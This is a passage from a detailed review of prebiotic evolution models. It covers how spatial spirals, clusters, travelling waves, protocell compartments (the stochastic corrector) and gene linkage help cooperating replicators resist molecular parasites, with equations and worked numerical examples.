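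According to the notes, the same is true of giving help, which answers Maynard Smith's objection to the well-mixed hypercycle. In space, if the descendants of a mutant that gives more help occupy the core of a spiral, the benefit stays within that spiral. Selection still acts among the molecules inside each spiral, but competition between spirals can outweigh it.

Local interaction also weakens the "once for ever" decisions that Eigen and Schuster expected, in which an established ring keeps out every rare newcomer. Rosas and Fontanari tested this with the simplest case, a replicator that needs another of its own kind to multiply. They fixed the molecules on a grid of 200 by 200 cells. In the well-mixed version of their equations, a small colony of mutants could never displace the residents, however efficient it was. On the grid, slightly better mutants still failed, but much better ones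 had a good chance of taking over, because a colony there stays dense enough for its members to help each other even when it is a tiny part of the population.

These results depend on help being cheap. The 1991 model leaves out the time that a helper loses as a template. Boerlijst and Hogeweg's 1995 paper adds this cost as a rate s at which each member suppresses the one that helps it. If k is the strength of help, d the decay rate and r the rate of copying without help, the cost begins to dominate when

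s > kd / r

In the paper's standard case, k is 0.5, d is 0.05 and r is 0.1, so the limit is 0.25. Above this limit, rings with an even number of members stop forming spirals. A ring of four breaks into patches, some with members 1 and 3 and others with members 2 and 4. One kind of patch slowly displaces the other, so half of the ring's members disappear even without a parasite. Rings with an odd number of members can still form spirals, but these arise from suppression, not help. Boerlijst and Hogeweg conclude that such costs tend to break the cycle.

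### Continuous concentrations

In the 1991 model, a cell either holds a parasite or doesn't. Another way to model the same chemistry is with concentrations that vary smoothly over space. Without the cost of helping, Boerlijst and Hogeweg's 1995 equations have the form

∂x_i/∂t = x_i [(1 − S)(r + k x_(i−1)) − d] + D∇²x_i

Here x_i is the local concentration of member i and S is the total concentration of all members, so 1 − S is the free space. The bracket contains terms for copying without help, copying with help from the previous member, and decay. The last term is diffusion, which raises the concentration of member i where it is lower than in the surroundings and lowers it where it is higher. These equations also produce spirals. The paper shows them for a ring of nine members, with a small disadvantage to helping included.

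In *Hypercycles versus parasites in a two dimensional partial differential equations model* (1994), Cronhjort and Blomberg used continuous concentrations and found that parasites could destroy hypercycles even when these formed spirals. Spirals alone therefore cannot explain the resistance to parasites in the 1991 model.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that molecules in the automaton come in whole numbers. Once the last parasite in a region dies, the region stays free of parasites until another arrives. A continuous concentration can become extremely small, but it never reaches zero. Diffusion spreads a trace of the parasite over the whole area, including the centres of the spirals, where no wave removes it. If A helps the parasite more than it helps B, the trace then grows relative to B.

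If one parasite starts 40 cells from the centre of a spiral and D is 0.16 cells squared per time unit, the value in the 1995 simulations, diffusion produces a concentration at the centre of about 7 × 10^(−14) parasites per cell after 100 time units, ignoring the motion of the waves. In the automaton, there would almost certainly be no parasite at the centre. In the continuous model, this trace would reach one parasite per cell about 600 time units later if it grew by 5 per cent per time unit.

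Whether the automaton or the continuous model is better depends on how many molecules the core of a spiral contains. A core of a few dozen molecules stuck to a mineral surface may well stay free of parasites for a long time. In solution, a cube with sides of 10 micrometres holds about 600,000 molecules at a concentration of one micromole per litre. With so many molecules, diffusion is more likely to bring at least one parasite into the core, and the continuous model becomes more accurate. The automaton's one molecule per cell may therefore make spirals look safer from parasites than they would be in a dense solution.

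Whole numbers cannot fully explain resistance to parasites, however, because Hogeweg and Boerlijst (1995), in *Spatial gradients enhance persistence of hypercycles*, also found it with continuous concentrations. They let the decay rate vary from place to place. Spirals drifted towards the region where they rotated fastest, and when the decay rate varied around a central point, one spiral settled there. If the decay rate dropped enough, the outer arms of this spiral broke up and formed new centres.

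Hogeweg and Boerlijst then added a strong parasite. If at least one of the outer spirals escaped the first wave of parasites, that spiral gradually pushed the parasites out, and the system returned to its earlier state. Unlike a uniform surface, the gradient provided a source of new spirals to replace those that parasites destroyed. The result applies only where the surroundings maintain a suitable gradient.

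### Clusters and short rings

After spirals failed to resist parasites in their continuous model, Cronhjort and Blomberg proposed in 1997 that clusters, small groups of replicators separated by empty space, could resist them. A parasite that enters a cluster destroys the cooperators there and then dies out because nothing is left to copy it. Healthy clusters nearby can then grow, divide and fill the gap. This works only if they do so faster than parasites spread from one cluster to the next. The empty space partly isolates the clusters, as a membrane would, but molecules can still drift across it.

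Clusters can also protect rings that are too short to form spirals. Sardanyés and Solé studied a ring of two members that help each other, together with a parasite. They compared equations for a well-mixed system with a two-dimensional cellular automaton. Both models had three possible outcomes: the parasite died out, everything died out, or the ring and the parasite coexisted.

In the well-mixed version, coexistence required an exact balance between the rates, as in the hypercycle equations without copying errors. In the automaton, coexistence occurred over a much wider range of rates. The populations fluctuated irregularly and formed clusters that helped the ring resist the parasite. Faster diffusion reduced this resistance, as expected if the protection comes from keeping the parasite away from some cooperators.

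### Three dimensions

A surface limits how molecules can get around each other, so a result found in two dimensions may not hold in a volume of liquid. In three dimensions, the counterpart of a spiral is a scroll-shaped wave that turns around a line rather than a point.

In *How fast do structures emerge in hypercycle-systems?*, Altmeyer, Wilke and Martinetz simulated a ring of six members in three dimensions. Since random starting positions produced very complex patterns, they began with a flat spiral and let it grow upwards. Each new layer formed slightly ahead of the one below in the direction of rotation, which produced a rotating screw. Once the screw had filled the available space, competition for empty cells slowly changed it into a stable cone.

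Altmeyer and colleagues measured the order in the pattern by counting how many neighbours of each molecule were its helpers. The measure settled at the same value in the flat spirals and in the cones, which corresponds to about one helper for every five occupied neighbouring cells. The third dimension therefore did not reduce the average access to help. But they simulated no parasites and left open whether the cones would resist them. This kind of protection requires a stable pattern, but the failure of the continuous spirals shows that stability alone is not enough.

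### When copying keeps producing parasites

In most of these tests, the modeller adds a parasite to an established pattern, but real copying errors would produce parasites all the time and everywhere, including in the spiral cores.

Parasites that arise through copying errors can threaten a spiral's core much more than a single parasite placed at random. On a grid of 200 by 200 cells with four spirals, each with a core of 20 cells, a single randomly placed parasite would have a 1 in 500 chance of landing in a core. If instead molecules in the core copy themselves into each of its cells once every five steps on average, and one copy in a thousand is a strong parasite, each core would produce a parasite about every 250 steps. Many of these would die by chance before doing any damage, but the core has to survive all the others.

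Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler built a model with continuing mutation. Each molecule was an RNA sequence of 56 letters on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, and a standard program calculated how it would fold. They chose eight target shapes at random as the members of a ring. Each molecule counted as the member whose target shape it most resembled, and the closer the resemblance, the better it helped. Each letter mutated with a probability of 0.00035, so about 2 per cent of copies contained an error.

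Runs that started with a few hundred random sequences first went through a disordered period. If enough members survived it, a spiral usually formed, and the sequences kept approaching their targets, but more slowly. The model also included target shapes for parasites, so mutation could turn a cooperator into a parasite. A parasite that gave no help coexisted with the ring for a while and was then driven out. New ones kept appearing, but they died before they could improve. Parasites that short-circuited the ring usually disappeared too, although a few runs ended with a shorter ring. Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler concluded that spatial hypercycles are evolutionarily very stable.

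However, their model gives cooperators a considerable advantage. A molecule decays faster the further its shape is from the target, where distance is the number of letter pairs that bind in one shape but not in the other. A member that differs from its target by nine pairs decays ten times as fast as a perfect one. Mutations that make a molecule a worse helper therefore also shorten its life. New parasites also decay quickly, because they start far from the ideal parasite's shape, and they have to evolve towards it before the ring drives them out. A damaged RNA strand that no longer helps, but lasts as long as before and is still a good template, would be much more dangerous, but such strands can hardly arise in this model.

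Hogeweg (2025) judges the spatial hypercycle less favourably in the lecture notes *Eco-evolutionary dynamics*, arguing that although spirals drive introduced parasites to extinction, they are vulnerable to ongoing mutations and so do not solve the problem of the error threshold. In the companion notes on prebiotic evolution, Hogeweg rejects two other possible reasons for this failure, the results with continuous concentrations and doubts about whether spirals exist in nature. Spiral waves do occur inside and between living cells, for example in fertilised eggs.

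A short-circuit mutant, which lets the ring skip a member, has to meet the member that it now helps. In the arms of a spiral, other bands usually lie between the two. All the members are present at the centre, and Boerlijst and Hogeweg (1995) report that such mutants can easily establish themselves there. According to Hogeweg's notes, a ring of five withstands a mutant that would reduce it to four, but a ring of seven is replaced by a ring of six. A possible explanation is that six members still form good spirals and complete a rotation sooner than seven do, whereas four members form no stable spirals at all. If so, competition between spirals would remove information from long rings while protecting them from ordinary parasites.

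Hogeweg also points out that spirals do not replicate. They compete, and a faster one can take over the territory of a slower one, but this leaves fewer spirals. When parasites destroy the last spiral, the system dies. On a uniform surface with a steady supply of new parasites, spirals may therefore only delay the collapse. To last, they would need a source of replacements, such as the gradient in the decay rate. In later models of replicases and parasites, waves do give rise to new waves.

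### Travelling waves of RNA

Experimenters have observed RNA spreading in waves without compartments, though they have not built an RNA hypercycle that forms spirals. Bauer, McCaskill and Otten (1989), in *Traveling waves of in vitro evolving RNA*, filled thin glass tubes with nucleotides, a dye that fluoresces when it binds to RNA, and Qβ replicase, the viral enzyme that Spiegelman's group had used. RNA that appeared at one place multiplied, diffused into the fresh solution next to it and multiplied again, so a bright front moved along the tube.

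The front advanced at about one micrometre per second, or 3.6 millimetres per hour. The RNA took less than a minute per generation, and a wave could continue for hundreds of generations with a population of about 10^11 molecules. When the RNA binds tightly to the replicase, the speed of the front is approximately

v = 2√(κD)

where κ is the rate at which RNA multiplies when it is still rare and D is the diffusion constant of RNA bound to replicase. Because of the square root, RNA that multiplies twice as fast produces a front that moves only 41 per cent faster.

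Bauer and colleagues detected evolution from changes in the speed of a front as new variants took over, and from differences in RNA size between samples taken at different places along the tube. In images that McCaskill and Bauer published in 1993, a faster variant arose within an existing wave, sped up the front and replaced the RNA it met.

In the tube, as in a spiral, a molecule's position determined its long-term success. The lineages that lasted were at the leading edge, with fresh solution ahead of them. A variant that arose far behind the front had little chance to spread, even if it copied faster. The experiment confirms that real RNA in a continuous liquid can diffuse slowly enough for selection to depend on location.

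The tube contained no cooperators, so the experiment does not show that locality protects them. The experimenters supplied the replicase throughout, and the RNA did not have to encode it. The front selected for whichever RNA multiplied fastest, as serial transfer had in Spiegelman's experiment. A test of protection would need leading molecules that depend on their neighbours to replicate.

### Cooperating bacteria on agar

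Amor, Montañez and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial mutualists and their parasites*, ran such a test with bacteria. They used two strains of *Escherichia coli*, one that released leucine but could not make isoleucine, and one that released isoleucine but could not make leucine. In a medium without either amino acid, the strains could grow only together. A third strain, the parasite, consumed one of the exchanged amino acids without supplying what its partners needed.

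The preprint, *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial hypercycles and their parasites* (2017), called the pair of strains a hypercycle. The published title refers to mutualists, and Amor and colleagues explain that the term "hypercycle" should be used with care. The strains feed each other but do not catalyse each other's copying, although similar equations describe their growth. A system with only two members would also not be expected to form spirals, but it does test the more general idea that help favours those who return it when it stays local.

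Amor and colleagues grew the bacteria in small wells of liquid, which they shook continuously to keep the strains well mixed. They measured each strain by the colour of its fluorescence, in nine replicates. Both cooperating strains grew less when the parasite was present. For the spatial condition, they placed 0.4-microlitre drops on agar, a solid gel, and let the colonies expand for four days. Each strain began at the same density.

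On agar, the parasite at first occupied much of the colony's edge. As the colony expanded, the cooperators left it behind, until it held only a few places at the front. Patches of parasites increased the distance between the two cooperating strains, so less of the exchanged amino acids reached them and growth slowed there. Where the cooperators lay side by side, they fed each other well and advanced faster. The front bulged outward there and closed off the parasites behind it.

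A formula that Amor and colleagues derived for the cooperating pair shows why the front depends on both strains. Its speed is

c = √(DKα₁α₂ / (2(α₁ + α₂)))

where D measures how fast the cells spread, K is the greatest possible density, and α₁ and α₂ are the rates at which each strain grows with the other's help. If one of these rates falls to a tenth of the other, the front slows to about 43 per cent of its speed with equal rates. If one falls to zero, the front stops. In the RNA wave, by contrast, a single molecule could multiply ahead of the rest, because the replicase was already there.

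Slow growth alone does not seem to explain why the parasite lost on agar. Amor and colleagues simulated individual cells and let the parasite grow 10 per cent faster than the cooperators, but the cooperators still excluded it from the front. The real parasite outgrew the cooperating pair in liquid with both amino acids added at 100 micromoles per litre, so it was not a weak strain in general.

The result applies to the expanding edge of a colony. Parasites could remain in the interior, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen once the colony ran out of space to expand. The experiment was also short, and its main analysis excluded the mutants that appeared, which averaged less than one visible patch per colony. It therefore supports local interaction as a defence against a known parasite, but doesn't test that defence against a continuing supply of new parasites.

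The parasite's role also depended on its surroundings. It carried resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin and released an enzyme that breaks the drug down. When Amor and colleagues added a lethal dose of ampicillin to the agar, the two cooperating strains could survive only with the former parasite's protection, and its share of the front stayed roughly constant as the colony grew. In a simulated colony with more ampicillin on one side, it kept its place at the front on that side but lost it on the other.

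## The stochastic corrector model

Unlike spirals on a uniform surface, compartments that grow and divide can replace the ones that parasites destroy. Bresch and colleagues' packages were compartments of this kind, and in 1987 Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter developed the idea into the stochastic corrector model. It describes protocells, simple compartments that grow and divide, passing their contents to two daughters. The model is called "stochastic" because chance determines which daughter each molecule ends up in.

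In the stochastic corrector model, a protocell with a better mixture of genes grows faster. Hubai and Kun point out in *Maximal gene number maintainable by stochastic correction* that the package model lacked this difference in growth, since every package divided at the same rate as long as it held at least one copy of each gene.

### How the model works

A gene in this model is a separate RNA strand with its own function. Szilágyi and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which each protocell has two genes. Both contribute to a metabolism, the reactions that make building blocks for copying and growth, and a protocell that lacks either gene cannot multiply. Neither gene helps the other directly, as the members of a hypercycle do. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two genes in one protocell, they change as

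dx₁/dt = a x₁ (x₁x₂)^(1/4) − d x₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂)/K

dx₂/dt = b x₂ (x₁x₂)^(1/4) − d x₂ − x₂(x₁ + x₂)/K

The factor (x₁x₂)^(1/4) represents the metabolism, which stops if either gene is missing. Both genes decay at the rate d, and the last term keeps their numbers from growing without limit. The constants a and b are the copying rates, and a is larger than b. Comparing the growth rates per molecule, as for the hypercycle and its parasite, gives

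d/dt ln(x₁/x₂) = (a − b)(x₁x₂)^(1/4)

The right side is positive whenever both genes are present, so the faster gene keeps gaining on the slower one. The metabolism speeds up the copying of both genes equally, so it doesn't restore the balance. As the slower gene becomes rare, the metabolism weakens until copying can no longer make up for decay, and both genes disappear. The protocell needs the faster gene, so that gene is not a parasite, but it can still destroy the mixture as a parasite would.

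Division interrupts this process. A protocell splits when the number of molecules inside it reaches a set size, and each molecule goes to one of the daughters at random, regardless of which gene it is. Szilágyi and colleagues stress that the split has to come before the internal competition ends, since by then at least one gene would be gone. Molecules do not move between protocells. Protocells also compete with each other, and those with the best mixtures of genes divide soonest and displace the others.

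Szathmáry and Demeter analysed this competition with the equations that Eigen had used for mutating molecules. They treated each possible mixture as a type of protocell, with random copying and sharing turning one type into another, much as mutation does. Any mixture that still has both genes can eventually give rise to any other. The population therefore settles into a stable distribution of types that always includes the best one.

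According to *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, no experiment illustrated such theories until 2016, when Matsumura and colleagues used droplets that pooled their contents instead of dividing.

### How chance restores a good mixture

Suppose a protocell starts with three slow genes and three fast ones and divides when it holds 12 genes. By then it has four slow genes and eight fast ones. If each daughter received an exact half, both would start with two slow genes and four fast ones, and the imbalance would grow with every generation.

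If each daughter instead receives six molecules at random, division has three possible results. In about 45 per cent of divisions, each daughter gets two slow genes and four fast ones, as before. In about 48 per cent, one daughter gets three of each, which is the original mixture, and the other gets one slow gene and five fast ones. In the remaining 6 per cent, one daughter gets all four slow genes and the other gets none and so cannot grow.

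Chance improves the mixture in one daughter at the other's expense, so the average daughter still has two slow genes and four fast ones. Selection then favours the better mixtures. If the scarcer gene limits growth, a daughter with three of each grows three times as fast as a sister with a single slow gene, and its descendants become more common. *Template coexistence in prebiotic vesicle models* describes chance in the same role, with random changes in small groups of molecules creating the differences between protocells that selection acts on.

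In *Quasi-Species and Aggregate Dynamics*, Eriksson, Görnerup and colleagues studied containers that divide into two halves with identical mixtures, instead of sharing their replicators randomly. The containers held fast replicators, which did nothing for the container, and slow ones, which made it grow. In theory, with infinitely many containers, the slow replicators dominated if selection among containers was strong enough. But in simulations with 100,000 containers, the fast replicators took over at every selection strength tested.

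The containers started with random proportions of fast replicators, so the lowest proportion among the 100,000 would typically have been about one in 100,000. In the model's equation, a small proportion grows as e^t, so this one reaches one-half after about 11.5 time units. Using a hundred times as many containers would lower the smallest starting proportion but add only 4.6 time units. Selection among containers therefore only delayed the takeover. If some containers had started with no fast replicators, the slow ones would have won. Random sharing can keep producing such containers.

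### Losing parasites without losing genes

Random sharing is much more likely to produce a daughter without parasites when each daughter receives few molecules. If half of a large pool is parasitic, a daughter that draws four molecules has a 1 in 16 chance of receiving no parasites, while one that draws 40 has a chance of about one in a trillion. If parasites make up only a tenth of the pool, these chances rise to 66 per cent and 1.5 per cent.

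A protocell can also be too small. When each molecule is equally likely to go to either daughter, a given daughter receives none of the n copies of a molecule with probability 1/2ⁿ. Losing a parasite this way benefits the daughter, but losing an essential gene is fatal. With m essential genes and n copies of each, the probability that a daughter receives at least one copy of every gene is (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^m.

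| Copies of each gene at division | Complete daughters with 3 genes | With 10 genes | With 100 genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 6% | almost none |
| 4 | 82% | 52% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 99% | 91% |

Each division replaces one protocell with two daughters, so the population grows only if more than half of the daughters are complete. With ten genes, four copies of each are barely enough. *Emergence and evolution of primeval metabolic systems* (Hubai, 2013) uses the term "assortment load" for the damage this random loss of genes does to a population.

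Vörös, Czárán and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off*, found both limits in a more detailed simulation. Each molecule was an RNA sequence whose folding determined which metabolic functions it performed. When a protocell needed seven functions, it had to hold at least 90 molecules at division, because protocells with fewer lost a function too often. In much larger protocells, the daughters resembled the parent so closely that dividing the molecules between them no longer corrected the mixture. The population's chances of survival also fell sharply below 750 protocells.

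Copying errors in this simulation kept producing strands with no function. These parasites persisted alongside the cooperators but stayed relatively rare. Many cooperative strands also evolved to perform two or three functions each, which reduced the assortment load because a daughter needed fewer different molecules to be complete.

Large protocells are less of a problem when useless mutants are copied no faster than working replicases. *Selection for Replicases in Protocells* reports that a larger size then generally helps, because replicases are more likely to share a protocell and can copy each other.

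### The second error threshold

Dividing information among separate genes avoids Eigen's limit on the length of a single strand but creates another limit, because random sharing and unequal copying can eliminate whole genes. Hubai and Kun call this limit the second error threshold and estimate its value.

The simulations usually had 1,000 protocells. A protocell grew faster if it held more molecules and if its genes were present in equal numbers, and it stopped growing if any gene was missing. At each step, the program picked a protocell with probability proportional to its growth rate and copied one of its molecules. When a protocell reached a set size, its molecules were divided at random between two daughters, which replaced it and another protocell chosen at random.

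With equal copying rates, about 100 genes could coexist if a protocell held 10,000 molecules on average, which is about 100 copies of each gene. The number of genes a protocell can maintain is roughly the square root of the largest number of molecules it can hold. The limit is fairly sharp. When protocells divided at 2,160 molecules, all of them were viable with fewer than 18 genes and none with more than 45. Adding more protocells helped little. In Hubai's thesis, increasing their number a thousandfold raised the limit from just under 30 genes to about 40.

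The table above covers a single division that starts with equal numbers of each gene. With ten copies of each of 100 genes, 91 per cent of daughters are complete after such a division. More copies are needed over many divisions because imbalances build up: a gene that has fallen from 100 copies to 50 has no tendency to recover within its protocell. A rough calculation shows how this could lead to the square-root rule. By chance alone, a gene with n copies tends to disappear after about n generations, so a line of protocells with m genes loses one of them about every n/m generations. Since protocells can at most double in number each generation, they can only make up for these losses if n is at least comparable to m. The total number of molecules, n times m, must therefore be of the order of m².

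Unequal copying lowers the number of genes that can coexist. In protocells that divided at 25,920 molecules, a single gene with a 10 per cent copying advantage made coexistence impossible once there were 12 genes. A single gene with a 10 per cent disadvantage did much less harm, probably because only that gene became rarer, whereas a faster gene makes all the others rarer. Hubai and Kun conclude that about 100 genes can coexist if their copying rates differ by no more than 1 per cent.

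They estimate that a cell running entirely on RNA needs at least 60 to 88 genes, so 100 would be enough. Silvestre and Fontanari were far more pessimistic, arguing that package models "should be discarded as possible solutions to the prebiotic information crisis", a conclusion that Hubai quotes and rejects. *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* says the stochastic corrector showed that even loose genes can overcome parasites, but that it is difficult to imagine such a protocell with more than a handful of different genes.

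The figure of 100 genes is best treated as an upper limit, because Hubai and Kun left out mutation and hence new parasites. Suppose one of their largest protocells contains 20,000 molecules at division and 1 per cent of them are parasites. Each daughter then receives 100 parasites, give or take about seven, so the daughters hardly differ and selection between them is weak. Improvements would also be slow to spread. If one of 100 copies of a gene became twice as effective, the protocell's total activity for that function would rise by only 1 per cent. *A New Replicator* gives the same two reasons for expecting selection among protocells to fail when the protocells hold too many genes.

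Hubai and Kun found that large protocells can have a less balanced mixture of genes when the genes are copied at different rates. With two genes, one copied 10 per cent more slowly, the mixture was most even in protocells of about 80 molecules and became less even above 100.

### Hypercycles inside protocells

Compartments can hold competing genes together without a hypercycle, but enclosing a hypercycle might still help. In 2002, Elias Zintzaras and colleagues compared the stochastic corrector with protocells that enclosed a hypercycle. According to a review by Szilágyi and colleagues, the stochastic corrector tolerated higher rates of harmful mutations and accumulated fewer of them, but the enclosed hypercycles reached a higher average fitness.

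Those hypercycles had only two members, which is the most favourable case for them. Longer rings are prone to short-circuits, which bypass members and leave a smaller ring, but a ring of two cannot be shortened this way. The stochastic corrector has no specific links to bypass. Hubai points out that a new gene can also join it more easily, because the gene only has to contribute to the shared metabolism. A hypercycle would have to rearrange its links to admit one. If protocells had to add genes one at a time, the ease of adding them would matter more than the difference in average fitness.

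### Linking genes into chromosomes

Joining genes into one strand, a chromosome, reduces both dangers that separate genes face. The replicase copies all the genes on a chromosome together, so none can outgrow the others. A daughter that receives the chromosome receives every gene on it.

With ten genes and four copies of each, random sharing leaves about 48 per cent of daughters missing at least one gene. If the same 40 copies are linked into four complete chromosomes, a daughter is incomplete only if it receives none of the four, which happens 6 per cent of the time.

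A chromosome with three genes takes three times as long to copy as a single gene, so competition inside the protocell favours loose genes. In *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues (2020) used simulations to test whether chromosomes could spread despite this disadvantage. Their protocells needed several kinds of gene, three in the standard case, and genes could join, break apart and mutate.

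Chromosomes spread in every case the researchers examined. When protocells with three essential genes, A, B and C, divided on reaching 21 genes, about half of all gene copies ended up in three-gene chromosomes, almost all with one copy of each gene. Another 21 per cent were in six-gene chromosomes, mostly with two full sets, and only 6 per cent were single. Pairs spread first, then chromosomes of three, so each step added only part of the copying disadvantage. A pair takes twice as long to copy as a single gene, but a chromosome of three takes only one and a half times as long as a pair.

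To find out why chromosomes succeeded, the researchers replaced random sharing with equal sharing, so that each daughter received half the copies of every gene. Chromosomes then lost their advantage, and no type dominated. When the genes also had very different copying rates, chromosomes appeared for a while and then disappeared. Chromosomes therefore seem to have succeeded mainly because they avoided the chance loss of genes, and to a lesser extent because they reduced internal conflict.

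Chromosomes still depend on the stochastic corrector as long as division is random. A protocell that divides at 12 genes has room for only two six-gene chromosomes, and half the time both go to the same daughter. In such small protocells, selection favoured chromosomes of three genes, which could be present in more copies. Larger protocells could support longer chromosomes. Linking genes also allowed protocells of a given size to maintain more kinds of gene.

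Szilágyi and colleagues also tested parasites. They made a quarter of all strands parasitic at the start, before any chromosomes had formed, and let these parasites copy 50 per cent faster than a normal gene. The parasites began to decline in the second generation and were gone after about 16 generations. The researchers attribute this complete disappearance to the lack of mutations that could produce new parasites, so the result shows only that a single invasion can be purged.

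Mutation kept producing genes that worked poorly. At an error rate of one in a thousand letters, about 8 per cent of copies had at least one new error in the 80 letters that determined a gene's function, and a single error cut a perfect gene's activity to 37 per cent. The protocells withstood this steady supply. But an error in that region did not make a gene copy faster, so the simulation did not include a continuing supply of parasites with a copying advantage.

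### Controlling the rate of copying

In the stochastic corrector model, a protocell divides as soon as it holds a set number of molecules, so copying cannot greatly outpace division. A real protocell would need some way to coordinate copying with division. Vörös and colleagues point out that replicators would burst their protocell if they multiplied faster than its membrane grew, and would become too dilute if they multiplied more slowly.

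Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, argues that life could not have begun without such coordination. In Koonin's account, protocells with a simple metabolism came before replicators. Replicators arose inside them, probably as parasites that used up resources, and lasted only because some came to benefit the protocell. The argument draws on an agent-based model, which simulates individual protocells, from a paper Koonin co-wrote, *Coevolution of reproducers and replicators at the origin of life* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2023).

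In each round of the simulation, protocells compete for 30 units of resources, and each can take at most one. Each then pays 0.3 units for upkeep and dies if it has nothing left. When it has stored five units, it tries to divide. A protocell without replicators succeeds with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise dies. If replicators are present, the probability becomes

p = 0.6 (1 + f), up to a maximum of 1

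where f is the share of replicators that benefit the protocell. Koonin calls these mutualists. In the main version of the model, the mutualists are self-sufficient, which means that they supply their own replicase. Parasites use that replicase and do nothing for the protocell. Every new copy costs the protocell 0.01 units.

Babajanyan and colleagues started with about 100 replicators in each protocell, on average half of them parasites, and gave parasites a copying rate constant 100 times that of mutualists. These protocells competed with others that had no replicators. With one copying or decay event per protocell in each round, parasites surged briefly, but then protocells with only mutualists appeared and took over. With 15 events per round, parasites spread too quickly for mutualist-only protocells to emerge, and all the protocells with replicators died out, leaving only the empty ones.

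Koonin describes the successful case as copying once per division. In the simulation, a protocell accumulates about 0.7 units per round, and an average newborn needs about 2.5 more units to reach the division threshold. That gives roughly four events per division at the slow rate and more than 50 at the fast rate.

Koonin emphasises that uncontrolled copying uses up the resources that a protocell needs to divide. But in these runs, making 15 copies uses at most 0.15 units per round, half as much as upkeep, so resource use is probably only part of the explanation. Slow copying also limits how far parasites can outgrow mutualists between divisions. If parasites double one and a half times for every doubling of the mutualists, the ratio of parasites to mutualists rises by 41 per cent over one mutualist doubling and 32-fold over ten.

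Slow copying also keeps the groups small. If nearly every event produces a new copy and division halves the contents, a newborn protocell ends up with about four replicators at the slow rate and more than 50 at the fast rate. Controlling the copying rate may therefore work partly by keeping the number of replicators low enough for protocells to lose their parasites by chance.

This model shares replicators between daughter protocells in a way that makes parasites unusually easy to remove. In the most successful version, a daughter is equally likely to receive any number of the parent's parasites, from none to all. If the parent has 50, the daughter receives none with probability 1/51. If each parasite independently had an equal chance of going to either daughter, that probability would be less than one in a thousand trillion. Babajanyan and colleagues also tried a version in which the daughters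 differed in size and received replicators in proportion. Protocells with replicators then won only in a small range of conditions, with slow copying and a low threshold for division. When the daughters received equal halves, protocells with replicators always lost.

The model also leaves out mutations that turn mutualists into parasites, so a protocell that has lost its parasites never acquires new ones, although Koonin considers new parasites inevitable. And the modellers set the copying rate themselves, so the simulation shows that restraint benefits the protocell but not how it could evolve. Inside a protocell, a replicator that copied more often would still become more common relative to the others. Koonin compares this conflict with cancer, in which cells escape the body's controls on their multiplication.

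Another version of the model had mutualists that could not copy themselves and parasites that could copy both themselves and the mutualists. Protocells with only mutualists were most likely to divide, but they eventually lost their replicators, which could not multiply. Copying burdened protocells with only parasites and gave them no benefit. Mixed protocells could keep their mutualists, but protocells without parasites outcompeted them. Koonin concludes that replicators could establish themselves only if each one both benefited the protocell and supplied its own replicase.

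That conclusion depends on replicators being optional. In the stochastic corrector, a protocell cannot grow without all its essential genes. If the replicase gene is one of them, protocells that lose it stop growing at once, and the other genes can be copied by its replicase without encoding their own.

If every replicator carried its own replicase gene, a protocell would hold many copies of that gene. Koonin expects selection to have merged the replicators into larger genomes, each with a single copy, which would save resources and make it easier to coordinate replication with cell division. Once a protocell had only one or a few such genomes, dividing them at random would too often leave a daughter with none, so selection would favour equal division. But equal division would also pass parasites on to both daughters. Koonin therefore suggests that as division became more exact, cells had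 to evolve defences that recognise and attack parasites.

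## Self-organised waves compared with membranes

In most of these protocell models, the parasite's properties stay fixed. A real parasite would keep evolving, and selection within any group favours the parasites that exploit it most. In *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009) tested whether structured populations can survive this evolution by placing the same replicase and evolving parasite on a surface and in dividing vesicles. The molecules on the surface organised themselves into travelling waves, while those in vesicles were separated into groups by membranes from the start.

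### A parasite with two evolving traits

Each square of a grid holds at most one molecule. A replicase binds a neighbouring molecule and copies it into an empty square, and cannot serve as a template while it does so. The parasite switches rapidly between a folded shape, which replicases cannot copy, and an open shape, which they can. The parasite's affinity for the replicase (a) and the fraction of time it spends folded (f) both mutate, with values between 0 and 1. The replicase does not mutate.

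A parasite and a replicase bind at the rate a(1 − f) and separate without copying at the rate 1 − a. Higher affinity (a) therefore helps the parasite bind more often and detach less often. Replicases bind each other at a rate of 0.6 and separate at a rate of 0.4.

To model vesicles, a second grid divides the surface into patches that molecules cannot leave. Folded parasites make their vesicle grow, as if they produced membrane, and a vesicle without them shrinks. A vesicle larger than 1,000 squares splits in two. The parasite therefore exploits the replicase but helps the vesicle. On the surface without vesicles, folding only prevents copying.

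In a well-mixed system, the replicase and the parasite can coexist stably only if the parasite spends enough time folded. The minimum rises steeply with affinity:

| Affinity (a) | Minimum time folded (f) | Binding rate, a(1 − f) | Separation rate, 1 − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 77% | 0.23 | 0 |

The parasite soon evolves past this limit. A mutant with higher affinity or less folding outcompetes other parasites, and the well-mixed system evolves to extinction. On the surface and in vesicles, the replicase and the parasite both persisted while the parasite continued to evolve.

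### Why the parasites become milder

Inside a vesicle, parasites evolve towards harsher exploitation, so the vesicle deteriorates with age. Vesicles with the harshest parasites die early or leave few daughters. In one run, Takeuchi and Hogeweg let only affinity evolve and found that all the surviving vesicles descended from vesicles whose parasites had low affinity. As in the stochastic corrector model, selection acted on chance differences between small groups.

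Parasites even made selection among vesicles more effective. In the earlier model in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution* (Hogeweg and Takeuchi, 2003), replicators copied themselves and vesicles rarely died, so selection among vesicles worked only with an imposed high death rate. With parasites, vesicles die without an imposed death rate, and those with the harshest parasites tend to die first.

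On the surface, replicases spread into empty squares at the front of a wave. Parasites multiply behind the replicases and use them up, leaving empty space at the back. A new wave usually begins when two or more replicases from the front become separated from the parasites and start a new population. Nearby parasites then reach this population, and it turns into a travelling wave.

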